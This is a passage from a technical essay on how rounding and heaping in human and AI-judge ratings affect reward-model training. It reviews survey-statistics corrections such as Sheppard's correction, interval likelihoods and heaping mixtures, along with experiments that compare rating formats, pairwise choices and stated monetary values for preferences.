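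These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because they count a pair as a conflict if its scores tie but the comparison has a winner. Suppose 20% of pairs are such ties. Adding a tiny random number to every score would break them, and the new order would match the comparison about half the time, so the conflict rate would fall by about 10 points without any new information. The RewardBench results are better evidence, since random tie-breaking wouldn't raise accuracy there.

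*TrustJudge* also tests the scores as training labels, using them to select preference pairs for training Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with a standard set. The model won 20.9% of comparisons when the labels came from ordinary five-point scores and 24.2% when they came from means on a 100-point scale. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 19.1% and 20.5%, so much of the gain may reflect longer answers.

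### When the probabilities are narrow or hidden

The mean works less well if the judge writes an explanation before giving a score. An explanation that calls an answer good but incomplete largely determines the score that follows. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a short explanation cut the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities from about 0.8 steps on the nine-point scale to 0.3. The accuracy of GPT-4o's means barely changed, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. These models were released in 2024, and newer models that reason at length may behave differently.

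Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but developers can instead ask the judge several times and average the answers. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten answers from GPT-4, its rank correlation with experts rose from 0.34 to 0.40 on the scale from 1 to 5, but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on the scale from 1 to 10. They had to make the model's output more random to get ten different answers, so averaging wasn't the only change.

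Other systems are built mainly to return these probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two such "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On seven sets of human ratings, they compared the most likely level with the mean level. For Jev, the mean matched the human labels significantly more often on four sets and significantly less often on none. For the Decider, the mean was significantly better on two sets and worse on two. The comparison was not quite like for like, because only the questions used for the most likely level included a "cannot assess" option. Rao and Callison-Burch also rounded each mean to the nearest level, which removes the decimals that break ties.

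### From AI judges to people

Kim and colleagues kept the responses the same, so their experiment shows that the numbers on a scale can by themselves cause scores to cluster. It doesn't show that human ratings cluster for the same reason. A person may choose 90 because they can't tell 88 from 92, while an AI judge may prefer 90 because people often write it. Stureborg and colleagues describe how models pick up this habit from human text as an open question.

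An AI judge's probabilities are also a poor measure of how much human opinions vary. Wang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was less certain about the HelpSteer2 responses on which human ratings varied more. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, at 0.24, and practically zero for verbosity. The full set of probabilities predicted the spread of human scores somewhat better than a single number did.

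The Thai exam shows how an AI panel can fail to reflect one human examiner's view. Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive statute, and the rubric didn't specify how to grade that. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave scores from 6 to 8. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 had averages near the majority's scores, and none consistently scored as low as the strict examiner. Averaging the AI judges' scores would give a precise number that doesn't show the examiners' disagreement.

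With human raters, developers can estimate the distribution only by asking several people or by asking the same person repeatedly. If human ratings of A and B followed the percentages in the table above, developers would need about eleven independent ratings of each response for the half-point difference to reach twice its standard error. Asking one person eleven times would be a poor substitute, because someone who remembers their earlier answer or always rounds the same way will repeat the same number.

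## How survey statisticians correct rounded answers

Statisticians have corrected for rounding in survey answers since the 1890s. The oldest method adjusts only the spread of the data, while later ones estimate who rounded and how coarsely. The later methods can be adapted to reward models, but they need assumptions that can easily fail when the reward model is a large neural network. Numbers without a source are again calculated from invented examples.

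### Sheppard's correction

Rounding usually makes data look more spread out than they are. On a scale with steps of size $d$, the unrounded score can lie up to half a step from the recorded one. If the rounding error is spread evenly over that range and is unrelated to the unrounded score, its variance of $d^2/12$ simply adds to the variance of the scores:

$$\text{Var(recorded)} \approx \text{Var(unrounded)} + \frac{d^2}{12}$$

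Sheppard's correction subtracts $d^2/12$ from the recorded variance, where $d$ is the width of the rounding interval. If the unrounded ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 5 on a 100-point scale and raters round to the nearest ten, rounding raises the variance from 25 to 33.3. A developer then needs a third more ratings to estimate the average with the same precision.

The correction doesn't change the average, so it doesn't affect a reward model trained with squared error. Schneeweiss and colleagues show that rounding to evenly spaced values has almost no effect on a regression slope when only the outcome is rounded. A reward model predicts ratings from text, so the ratings are its outcome. Rounding the predictor does shrink the slope. If a developer used the ratings above to predict whether users return, the estimated effect would be a quarter too small.

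Schneeweiss and colleagues find that the correction works well for normally distributed data when the rounding step is no more than about two standard deviations. They also tested a slightly larger step by sorting the simulated heights of 272 men into three groups six inches apart. The correction reduced the variance from about 10 to about 7, close to the true 7.3.

Sheppard's correction fails when the data stop abruptly at the ends of the scale. If opinions are spread evenly from 0.5 to 5.5 and recorded as whole numbers from 1 to 5, the true variance is 2.08 and the recorded variance is 2.00, so subtracting another 0.08 makes the estimate worse. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and raters round to tens, rounding adds 16.7 to the variance, twice what the correction subtracts. Ratings often pile up at the ends of the scale, so the correction is unreliable for them.

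Uneven rounding requires a different correction. If raters prefer even numbers and choose one whenever their opinion lies within 0.75 of it, rounding adds 0.146 to the variance instead of 0.083, according to the formula of Schneeweiss and colleagues. The average stays about the same. *Probabilistic Rounding and Sheppard's Correction* extends the method to mixtures, in which people round by different rules.

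Developers who average several votes and then round, as NVIDIA did, are rounding fractions, and *Rounding of discrete variables* (Janson, 2025) gives exact formulas for this case. Averages of three whole-number votes are multiples of one third, and rounding them typically adds 0.074 to the variance. Averages of two votes cause more trouble because many end in .5. If half of them do and the software always rounds these up, the overall mean rises by a quarter of a point.

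### Replacing the number with an interval

When the steps are too coarse for Sheppard's correction, Schneeweiss and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Let $r$ be the average latent quality of a response and $s$ the standard deviation of raters' perceptions around it. If a recorded score $y$ stands for any value between $a$ and $b$, and perceptions are normally distributed, its probability is

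$$P(y) = \Phi\left(\frac{b-r}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-r}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is an interval-censored likelihood. For a score of 80 from someone who rounds to tens, $a$ is 75 and $b$ is 85.

The formula also handles the top of the scale, where $b$ is infinite. In the earlier example, a good answer has quality 5 and an excellent one has quality 6, on a scale that ends at 5. With noise of half a step, 84% of raters give the good answer a 5 and 99.9% give the excellent one the same rating. Those shares correspond to qualities of 5 and 6, so the likelihood recovers the full step that averaging loses. But only about one rating in 740 of the excellent answer would be below 5, so the estimate would depend on a few stray ratings and on the assumption that human opinion is normally distributed even in the extreme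 tail.

### When the rounding process can be ignored

The interval likelihood treats the intervals as given, even though chance played a part in how coarsely each value was recorded. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) sets out two conditions under which this is legitimate. The data must be coarsened at random, meaning that every value inside a recorded interval was equally likely to produce that interval. The parameters that describe the coarsening must also be distinct from those that describe the data, so that knowing how people round provides no further information about what they think.

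Suppose raters can use a fine slider or five buttons, and the software records which one they used. If they prefer buttons for long answers, the developer can treat each click as an interval of scores, provided the model includes answer length. If they switch to buttons because they feel awkward giving a very low score, choosing the buttons is evidence of low quality, and ignoring that would bias the estimate.

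Heaped ratings violate the first condition even when rounding has nothing to do with quality. Suppose 30% of raters report whole numbers exactly, 30% round to fives and 40% round to tens. A recorded 80 could then come from any score between 75 and 85, but not with equal probability. A rater whose unrounded score is 80 always records 80, one at 78 does so 70% of the time, and one at 76 only 40% of the time. Treating every 80 as "somewhere between 75 and 85" ignores these differences.

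Informative heaping, where rounding depends on the true value, is a more serious violation because the statistician must model that dependence as well as the possible kinds of rounding.

### Mixing exact and rounded answers

Wang and Heitjan proposed such a model in 2008 for the number of cigarettes people say they smoke. Each answer is either exact or rounded to the nearest 5, 10 or 20, and nobody observes which. Wang, Shiffman and colleagues (2012), in *Truth and Memory*, describe how it works. A smoker who has 14 cigarettes in mind says 14 if reporting exactly, 15 if rounding to fives, 10 if rounding to tens and 20 if rounding to whole packs. Going the other way, an answer of 5 could be an exact 5, or anything from 3 to 7 rounded to the nearest five. The probability of an answer $y$ is the sum over all combinations of a true count $w$ and a rounding type $g$ that lead to it:

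$$P(y) = \sum_{(w,g)\,\to\, y} P(w)\,P(g \mid w)$$

The last term allows people with higher counts to round more coarsely. The model assumes that answers not divisible by five are accurate and that the popular numbers come from rounding rather than some other mistake.

Crawford, Weiss and Suchard (2015), in *Sex, Lies and Self-Reported Counts*, find models of this kind too rigid. If someone reports 35 and the model allows rounding only to the nearest five, the true count must lie between 33 and 37. The model also rules out someone with a true count of 93 reporting 99. They instead model the answer as drifting up or down from the true count in random steps, with a pull towards nearby round numbers. That seems realistic for memories of the distant past, but perhaps unnecessary for a rating someone has just formed.

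Shook-Sa and colleagues use a simpler mixture of exact answers and answers rounded to tens. If rounding is unrelated to the true value, they can correct an average with a little algebra. Suppose everyone's unrounded score for a response is 73, 40% report it exactly and 60% say 70. The recorded average is 71.2. The developer can round all the recorded scores to tens, which gives the average that would have resulted if everyone had rounded, in this case 70. The unrounded average is then

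$$\frac{71.2 - 0.6 \times 70}{0.4} = 73$$

The method needs a good estimate of the 40%, and dividing by a small share magnifies chance errors. The method also goes wrong when heaping is informative. In one set of simulations by Shook-Sa and colleagues, half of the people with counts below 5 reported exactly, but only a fifth of the others did. Most of the estimators that assumed the same share for all counts were biased. Allowing a different share in each rounding interval removed the bias.

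### Recalled cigarettes and logged cigarettes

Statisticians can rarely compare rounded answers with the truth. Wang and colleagues came close, with data from 236 smokers who recorded each cigarette in an electronic diary for 16 days before trying to quit. At three clinic visits, the smokers also recalled how many cigarettes they had smoked on each day since the last visit.

The recalled counts heaped at multiples of 10 and 20, while the diary counts hardly did. This is good evidence that the heaps come from reporting, not from people rationing themselves to exactly one pack a day. People who smoked more on average also recalled smoking more, with a correlation of 0.77, but the day-to-day correlation within each person was only 0.29.

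To separate memory errors from rounding, Wang and colleagues assumed that each person first misremembers the count and then may round it. In the fitted model, when the logged count doubled, the remembered count rose by only about 21%, whereas with unbiased memory it would also have doubled. Under the model's equation, a typical smoker who logged 10 cigarettes remembered about 19, and one who logged 40 remembered about 28. Missed diary entries could explain some of this, since random errors in the diary would also weaken the relationship between logged and remembered counts.

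Rounding was common too, and it depended on the number of cigarettes and how long ago they were smoked. For the day of a clinic visit, 48% of recalled counts were multiples of five, compared with as many as 70% for earlier days. Someone who remembered 41 cigarettes rounded 84% of the time for an earlier day and 51% for the day of the visit. When Wang and colleagues used the model to reconstruct the remembered counts, 23% to 27% were still multiples of five. A smooth distribution would give about 20%, so the model may have left a little heaping.

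The estimates changed greatly when the model ignored differences between people. In that version, a doubling of logged cigarettes appeared to correspond to a 60% increase in remembered ones. Applying this method to ratings would therefore also require rater identifiers.

Correcting only the rounding would have left the memory errors in place. Correcting ratings has the same limitation, because at best it recovers the score a rater had in mind, which may still be a misjudgement. Survey answers can be checked against a diary, but there is no comparable record of true quality for checking ratings.

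### Reporting bounds instead of estimates

To make fewer assumptions, the economists Manski and Molinari suggested in 2010 that researchers infer how coarsely a person rounds from all of that person's answers, then replace each answer with the interval it could stand for. An answer of 80 becomes 75 to 85 if the person has only used multiples of ten, but it could be taken almost literally if they answered 83 elsewhere.

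Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, examined how people in a long-running American survey stated the percent chance of future events. Each person's rounding habits were quite stable from one wave of interviews to the next, which supports inferring those habits from the person's other answers. But the habits varied between topics such as health and the economy, so Giustinelli and colleagues infer them separately for each topic and part of the scale.

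Bounds are safe but often wide. If a rater who rounds to tens scores two responses 80 and 70, the true difference could be anything from 0 to 20. Adding more such raters doesn't narrow the bounds on the average difference, even though their disagreement would probably make the ordinary average quite accurate, because the bounds are calculated without any assumption about how opinions vary within the interval.

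Bounds are still useful as a fallback. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited decision models, including Jev, and tried to measure how much a single word in the input changed the log-odds of an answer when the probabilities were rounded to two decimals. The interval-censored model failed the audit's test of whether its 90% intervals contained the exact effect often enough, so the audit reported bounds for Jev instead. For example, if the rounded probability is 0.95 without a word and 0.97 with it, the word's effect on the log-odds could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.82. When a probability is displayed as 1.00, its log-odds have no upper bound.

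Even when the audit fitted the same model to unrounded probabilities, the intervals for a word's effect contained the exact value only about half the time, so rounding wasn't the only problem. A likelihood can handle rounding correctly and still give misleading results if the rest of the model is wrong.

### Filling in plausible unrounded values

Another approach is to replace each rounded answer with several plausible unrounded ones, analyze each version of the data and combine the results. Drechsler and Kiesl (2016) did this with incomes. They first estimated how likely people were to round, then drew new values for the reported incomes before calculating statistics such as poverty rates, according to *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (Bertarelli and Gardini, 2026).

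Bertarelli and Gardini applied a similar method to an Italian health survey, in which cigarette counts heap at multiples of 5 and 10. They let the probability of each kind of rounding depend on the true count.

| Daily smokers in Italy | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cigarettes per day | 11.80 | 11.83 |
| Median | 10.00 | 10.96 |
| Share smoking 20 or more | 23% | 12% |

The mean barely changed because errors in both directions canceled, but the share of heavy smokers fell by almost half. This is because many people who say they smoke 20 cigarettes a day smoke 16 or 18, and the official definition of a heavy smoker starts at 20.

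In simulations, reported counts overstated the share of heavy smokers by 74% when rounding depended on the count and by 35% when it didn't. The corrected estimates were close to the truth, even with a simplified model of the true counts. But the simulated smokers rounded exactly as the method assumes. If some real smokers do limit themselves to one pack a day, the model would wrongly move some of them below 20, and the corrected estimate of 12% would be too low.

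A developer who trains a reward model on average scores may not need to correct for rounding. But raters often round to 80, so a developer who trains only on answers scored 80 or higher will include many that raters considered slightly worse than 80.

### A loss function that allows for heaping

The mixture can also serve as a loss for a reward model trained on 100-point ratings. This is an adaptation of the survey method, not an established technique. The reward model predicts $r$ from the text of the response, and $\pi_g$ is the share of ratings with rounding type $g$. The probability of a recorded score $y$ is then

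$$P(y \mid r) = \sum_g \pi_g\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b_g-r}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a_g-r}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the ends of the interval that $y$ stands for under rounding type $g$. The sum includes only the types that could have produced $y$, and the loss is $-\log P(y \mid r)$.

Suppose a rater records 80, the model predicts a reward of 77 and the noise $s$ is 5.

| Rounding type | Share | Interval | Probability of the interval | Share × probability |
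|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3 | 79.5 to 80.5 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| To fives | 0.3 | 77.5 to 82.5 | 0.325 | 0.097 |
| To tens | 0.4 | 75 to 85 | 0.601 | 0.240 |

The likelihood is the sum of the last column, about 0.36, and the loss is 1.03. Rounding to tens contributes 0.240 of the total, so the chance that this rater rounded to tens is about 0.67, up from a prior of 0.4.

For a single rating, the new loss is similar to squared error. It still favors a reward of 80, but it pulls a prediction of 77 upward only about four fifths as strongly as if the 80 were exact. The difference is larger when raters round some answers more coarsely than others. In the earlier example, raters scored an easy answer at exactly 59 and rounded their scores for a technical answer of quality 60 to multiples of 25. The technical answer had the lower average because 69% of raters gave it 50 and 31% gave it 75.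 With noise of 5 points, those shares imply a quality of 60, so the likelihood correctly ranks the technical answer higher.

The loss can also account for raters who express no opinion. In PRISM, scores piled up at 50, where the slider started. Suppose 5% of raters never move the slider, the others report exactly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the model predicts a reward of 77 and the recorded score is 50, there is a 98% chance that the rater never moved the slider. The score then has almost no effect on the predicted reward, whereas squared error would pull it strongly towards 50. Recording whether the slider moved would be simpler and more reliable than inferring it.

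No published reward model seems to have been trained with a rounding mixture, although one could exist under another name. The closest method may be that of *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which people sort segments of an agent's behavior into classes such as "very bad" and "good". Its model divides the range of predicted rewards into intervals and gives the highest probability to the class whose interval contains the prediction. This handles coarse categories, but it assumes that everyone uses the same boundaries, and it does not model a mixture of exact and rounded scores.

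### What reveals the rounding shares

The shares were given in the worked example, but a developer would have to estimate them, mainly from the final digits of the reported scores. If the unrounded scores are smoothly distributed, the shares above produce the following pattern in the middle of the scale.

| Recorded score | From exact raters | From raters using fives | From raters using tens | Total |
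|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a multiple of five | 24% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Multiple of five but not of ten | 3% | 15% | 0% | 18% |
| Multiple of ten | 3% | 15% | 40% | 58% |

The developer sees only the totals but can use them to work out how many raters round. Exact raters give scores that aren't multiples of five 80% of the time, so if 24% of all scores are of this kind, 30% of raters report exactly. These raters account for 3 of the 18 percentage points in the middle row. The other 15 come from raters who round to fives. Half of their scores are multiples of ten, so they make up 30% of raters. The remaining 40% round to tens. Whipple's index would show only that 70% round in some way.

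Knowing who gave each rating helps much more. After a single 80, there is still a one-in-three chance that the rater doesn't round to tens. If the same rater scores ten different responses and every score is a multiple of ten, that chance falls below one in a thousand, assuming people stick to one rounding habit.

With ratings on a five-point scale, you can't tell whether a 4 came from a careful judgement or a vague one. Ordinal regression is the practical alternative for these ratings, though it estimates only the thresholds between categories, not a separate mixture of rounding types.

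### When rounding depends on quality

Fixed shares are wrong if people round good and bad answers differently. Giustinelli and colleagues found that about half of their respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while only about 5% did the reverse. Raters might similarly distinguish 96 from 98 but not 66 from 68.

Suppose raters round to tens below 90 and report whole numbers from 90 up. A rater would then record an opinion of 87 as 90 but an opinion of 93 as 93, so a recorded 90 stands for anything from 85 to 90.5. A loss with fixed shares would center that range on 90 and overrate most of the answers scored 90.

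The remedy is to let the shares vary with latent quality, as the cigarette models do. Since quality also varies within each interval, Bertarelli and Gardini split each interval into one-unit pieces, each with its own rounding probability. A reward model could do the same with ten pieces for each score rounded to tens, which would add little computation.

Estimating how the shares vary is harder. If no answers receive scores between 81 and 89, raters may be rounding heavily in that range, or there may be few answers of that quality. Distinguishing these explanations requires either assuming that the distribution of quality has no sudden gaps or learning the raters' rounding habits from other answers.

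### Why a flexible reward model makes this harder

Survey models predict how many cigarettes people smoke from a few facts such as age and sex, so they can fit a spike at exactly 20 only as rounding. A reward model with billions of parameters can fit the spike without rounding. If each response has one rating, the model could memorize that this response scored 80 and that one 83, and reduce the noise $s$ to nearly zero. A rater who never rounds would then give every recorded score with near certainty, so the loss would be lowest when the estimated rate of rounding is zero, which removes the correction.

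Even without memorizing scores, a flexible model can learn the effects of rounding as if they were facts about quality. Suppose an answer is worth 71 points, and a clearer layout and a useful example each add 2. Rounded to the nearest five, the plain answer gets 70, and the answer with either or both improvements gets 75, so the second improvement appears to add nothing. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found such false interactions in simulated survey answers. When the underlying effects were additive, its test for interactions should have given a false positive in 5% of datasets. With answers rounded to whole numbers and cut off at the ends of the scale, the rate was clearly above 5% in 19 of 20 settings. Disagreement between raters would smooth out much of this distortion, but a model trained on very consistent ratings could learn it.

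Letting the model adjust the noise for each response creates another ambiguity. The technical answer, with 69% of its scores at 50 and 31% at 75, has a quality of 60 if the noise is 5 points. If the noise is 8 points, the same percentages imply a quality of 58.5, which again puts it below the easy answer at 59. The only visible difference would be that about one rater in 230 would give a score of 25 if the noise were 8 points.

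A developer could avoid most of these problems by estimating the noise and the rounding shares before training the reward model, then holding them fixed. This would require a sample of responses that several identified raters had all scored.

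## Experiments that change the question put to annotators

Statistical corrections estimate what annotators meant from answers they have already given. A developer can instead ask them a different question. Several experiments have had people judge the same material in different formats, and the format often changes the answers. Showing that one format gets closer to what people think is harder, because few experiments measured how often people change their answers when asked the same question again. Numbers without a source are again calculations from published figures or invented examples.

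### Ratings against rankings

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and direct choices for answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. A second group of 13 saw the same answers as 500 pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into choices, with the higher-rated answer as the winner, and compared them with the second group's choices. They ran the same comparison with GPT-3.5 on 42,000 pairs.

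| Verdicts from ratings and direct choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 41% | 42% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements involve a tie, and some of the ties come from coarse ratings. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs tied. When both formats produced a winner, the winners chosen by people matched in 66% of pairs.

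The human result also mixes the effect of the question with differences between people, because different people answered the two questions. Bansal and colleagues measured 62.7% agreement between one person's direct choice and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the ratings and the direct choices agree 63.1% of the time. People answering different questions therefore agreed about as well as people answering the same one. The format may still have had some effect, since each side of the second comparison combined three people's judgements and should have been less noisy.

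Asking the same person the same question twice gives a better baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 graded comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better", though the difference could easily be chance in a sample this small. If people change about a third of their own preferences within three days, a 60% mismatch between formats is less surprising.

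Some of the written explanations suggest that annotators tend to check a single answer against the instructions, but look for differences between answers when they have two. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling and set strict rules, which both answers broke. People who rated the answers individually listed the broken rules and gave the second answer the lower score. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

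Later data suggest a smaller conflict between ratings and pairwise preferences. When NVIDIA's annotators gave both for the same pairs, nearly all their strong preferences came with large rating differences. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), an earlier experiment with videos of computer-generated gestures, reported agreement between raters of 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for ratings, but both methods led to similar conclusions about which gestures looked more human.

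### Models that do best on their own test

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on direct choices. Both sets of labels came from GPT-3.5 because there was too little human data. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and human judges compared the chosen answers with those from an older OpenAI model.

When people judged answers by choosing between them, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favors the model trained on the same kind of label. For the human judges, this conclusion depends heavily on the result for choices, because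 the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within chance error for 553 prompts.

The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Converting the ratings to choices and training both reward models with the same loss did not remove it, so the difference must come from the labels. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the labels and the evaluation in that test. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's ratings could learn quirks that appear only when GPT-3.5 is asked for a rating, and would then score well whenever GPT-3.5 rated the results. Developers should therefore evaluate a model with at least one format not used to train it.

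### The same words on a different screen

A developer can change the labels annotators give without changing the answer options. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for marking whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Three annotators labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets in every layout.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
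|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

If offensiveness is normally distributed, annotators moving their threshold by about a fifth of a standard deviation would produce the difference between the highest and lowest share in either column. Fatigue may have contributed, because people who went through all the tweets twice marked fewer of them in whichever task came second. On the single screen, people may have ticked one box and moved on, or concentrated on the distinction between the two categories. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

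They then trained a small language model, BERT, separately on the labels from each layout. Predictions of offensive language from the single-screen model agreed with those of the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen model was also the least accurate on offensive language, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others. For hate speech, its accuracy was in the middle of the range.

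That is good evidence that layout affects a trained model, but the models didn't do better on test labels collected with the layout they were trained on. The layouts may therefore have affected how carefully people answered more than how they understood "offensive". Kern and colleagues found no layout that was best overall and suggest using several. Using several would also be sensible for preference data, where annotators often score helpfulness, correctness and clarity on the same screen.

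The wording of the question can also matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a delivery vehicle earns points for its moves on a grid, then showed them pairs of short routes. Some people answered "Which path do you prefer?", some "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and some "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A route that picks up a coin but leads away from the goal can score well on the second question and badly on the third.

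The question about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly but significantly towards the points earned along the route, while the question about decision-making produced no significant shift. When the learning method assumed the kind of preference the question asked for, both altered questions led more often to a reward function that produced nearly optimal driving. The experiment is stronger because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true rewards, but they had only nine people per question. They also note that the distinction mostly disappears when a language model gives a single answer, so it matters more for tasks with many steps.

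### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that choices within prompts can't determine the best model, also tested the alternative they recommend. They asked five labelers, some students and some hired online, for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers rather than the worse one. The labelers gave amounts for over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset, and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing a winner.

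Two of the published examples show that the amounts can preserve large differences in how much better one answer is than another. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?", and the labeler valued the improvement at 6.34 in the dataset's units. In the other, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the improvement was valued at 0.13. The first improvement counts almost 50 times as much as the second. On a graded scale that scores "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3, it would count at most three times as much.

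Whitfill and Slocum argue that the labels contain real information about preference strength, because a model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on choices. But squared error also depends on the size of the predictions, and only the model trained on amounts had learned how large its reward gaps should be. Suppose the amounts average zero, counting those in favor of the second answer as negative, and have a variance of 1. A model whose gaps have the same average and variance but no relation to the amounts has a squared error of 2. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts a gap of zero has an error of 1, which is 50% lower. A fairer test would first rescale the gaps of the model trained on choices to fit the amounts as well as possible.

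### Whether the amounts are smooth

People who name a sum of money may well prefer $1, $5 and $10, just as raters prefer multiples of ten. Whitfill and Slocum describe the distribution of the amounts as smooth, with a single peak and thin tails, but they divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation before pooling them, which can hide heaping.

Suppose five labelers answer only in whole dollars, and their answers have standard deviations of $1.50, $2, $2.50, $3 and $4. Dividing each labeler's answers by that labeler's standard deviation turns $3 into 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1 and 0.75. Up to three standard deviations, the pooled answers take 24 different values, although no labeler used more than 12 amounts. They would look smooth in a histogram with fairly wide bars. The dataset also mixes answers to two questions, which would blur any remaining peaks. Some labelers gave amounts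 of money, and others gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

Anyone with the raw amounts and the labelers' identities could check this by counting how many round amounts each labeler gave. Until someone does, the published histogram is weak evidence against heaping.

The shape of the histogram is also weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair and makes no assumption about how gaps are distributed across pairs.

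Labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were fairly similar, and normalization would remove exaggeration by a constant factor anyway, but it wouldn't remove uneven exaggeration. A labeler who wants to seem responsible may overstate the importance of safety by naming a large sum for correcting a medicine dose, since they won't have to pay it. Another may understate the importance of safety by naming a small sum because they don't take the medicine.

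The data can't show how large these errors are, because only one person valued each pair. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time, but Whitfill and Slocum don't report how closely their amounts matched. Normalization could also remove real differences. If one labeler happened to receive more pairs with serious errors, dividing by that person's larger standard deviation would make those errors look less important.

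### What the amounts did for training

The most direct test used pairs of imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers stated which answer to each prompt they preferred and how much the improvement was worth, then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary direct preference optimization on the choices with a version that fits the stated amounts. The version with amounts favored the model labelers preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts did so 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for choices alone.

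I find this the most convincing result in the paper, though it has two weaknesses. The same labelers gave both the amounts and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached a verdict by adding up their own amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to inflate the result.

Another experiment used a reward model to simulate labels. Training on the exact reward gap between responses produced a 50% higher average reward than training only on which response won, but real annotators can't supply exact gaps.

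The last experiment trained a real chatbot, based on Mistral-7B, on the human data.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
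| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As hoped, the results were better on important pairs and worse on style. But both models favored the preferred answer only slightly more often than chance. The results for style match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so they may come from very few pairs. Whitfill and Slocum describe the gain on Arena-Hard as almost 55% more wins, which is about ten extra wins in 500 prompts.

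The results also varied greatly with the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a tenth of the penalty, the model trained on amounts favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the one trained on choices 50%. With two and a half times the penalty, both fell to 34%. When the results were weighted by the stated amounts, the model trained on amounts did better at all three settings. This suggests that training on amounts helped the model prioritize the comparisons that mattered more to annotators, but the results are too unstable to show how much it helped.

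### How many options people can use

Most developers will continue to use fixed categories, and psychologists have long studied how many to offer. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four categories did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and how well they distinguished between people. Results improved up to about seven categories.

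The improvement probably slows down because each added category preserves less additional variance in opinions. If opinions are normally distributed and the thresholds are in the best possible places, two categories preserve 64% of the variance, four preserve 88%, seven 96% and eleven 98%. Beyond seven, any extra difficulty in choosing between options can outweigh the small gain.

Other findings are largely consistent with this. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was 0.64 to 0.67 with four categories and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. Cox concluded in an older review, summarized in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, that two or three options are too few and more than nine add little.

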